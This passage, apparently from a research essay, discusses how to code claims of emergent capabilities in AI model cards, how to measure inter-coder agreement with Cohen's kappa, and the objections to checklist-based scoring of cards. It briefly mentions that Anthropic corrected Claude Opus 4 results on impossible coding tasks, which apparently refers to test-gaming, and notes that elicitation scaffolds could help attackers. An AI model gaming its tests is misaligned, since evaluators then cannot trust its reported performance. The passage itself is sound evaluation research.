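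The first two codes for Mythos Preview depend on which documents the coder reads. A coder who read only the card's introduction, release decision and cyber section, and not the technical post, would record that Anthropic had not stated the origin. Researchers should therefore decide in advance whether to count announcements and technical posts. They should probably code these separately from the card, because a developer may put its boldest claims in a post and its caveats in the card.

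GPT-6.2 raises a different difficulty, because a developer can run an exploratory test such as EUREKA-Bench without claiming that a capability emerged. Researchers coding the cards need a separate value for "searched, but made no claim". Otherwise they would record a developer that searched and found nothing the same way as one that never searched.

The scheme also works for a single-sentence claim. A coder could record that the voice imitation in the GPT-4o card came up during testing, but would have to leave the item on attempts empty.

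At least two people should code each claim independently, and the study should report how often they agree. Simple agreement can be misleading. Suppose each coder marks 90% of claims as side effects and the other 10% as surprises. Even if they chose at random, they would agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of claims. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

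If the coders agreed on 90% of claims, kappa would be (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44, only moderate agreement. Low agreement would suggest that either the cards or the coding instructions are ambiguous about what "emergent" means.

A profile of each claim on the nine items is more informative than a total score, and it lets readers find the items relevant to their own question. Adding the items up would be a mistake because their importance depends on the claim. The number of attempts, for example, matters a great deal for a claim about a jump in performance but hardly at all for a claim about training. Corrections are also hard to score, since a card without one may be accurate or may just never have been checked.

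### Objections to judging cards by what they include

A complete card can still be wrong. The Claude Opus 4 card would have scored the same on a checklist before and after Anthropic corrected its results on impossible coding tasks. The existing studies have this weakness too. The Future of Life Institute has to assume that companies' official reports are truthful, and Stelling and colleagues assess whether a commitment exists but not its quality.

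But a detailed card helps other people find errors, though they often also need access to the model to confirm them. OpenAI stated that it had used the single-answer version of the virology test, so Reed and colleagues could see why o3 and o1 might have tied. From the two scores alone, they would have had much less evidence.

Scoring may also reward length, in documents that are already too long for most people to read. Whether it does seems to depend on the questions. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute rated the biology and chemistry tests in the Claude 4 card as highly detailed and those in the o3 card as moderately detailed. The Claude 4 card was almost four times as long. On STREAM, however, the o3 card met 55% of the applicable criteria for one test, while the Claude 4 card met at most 48% for any test. A general impression of detail may partly reflect length, whereas a checklist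 covers particular facts, many of which, such as the number of questions or the experts' score, take less than a line.

A checklist can also distort what companies write, since they may focus on the items that are scored and neglect the rest. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that public assessment might encourage companies to make strong commitments mainly for their reputation. Outsiders can reduce this problem, but not eliminate it, by checking some of the answers.

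The last objection is that detail may help attackers or competitors. Reed and colleagues suggest that developers remove the most sensitive parts of an example question, such as the name of a pathogen. Publishing a single example also carries much less risk of contamination than publishing the whole test. For elicitation, they propose that developers give the full details to an independent third party, which publicly confirms that the testing followed good practice. STREAM already gives developers credit for information they withhold for stated security reasons if a third party vouches for it.

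Readers then have to trust the third party, as they do with METR's heavily redacted assessment of Anthropic. But most of the nine items above wouldn't need a third party, because an attacker gains little from knowing how many attempts a developer made or which older model it used for comparison. The main exception is elicitation, because a scaffold that helps testers get exploits out of a model would also help an attacker. For that item, a third party's confirmation may be the most the public can safely get.
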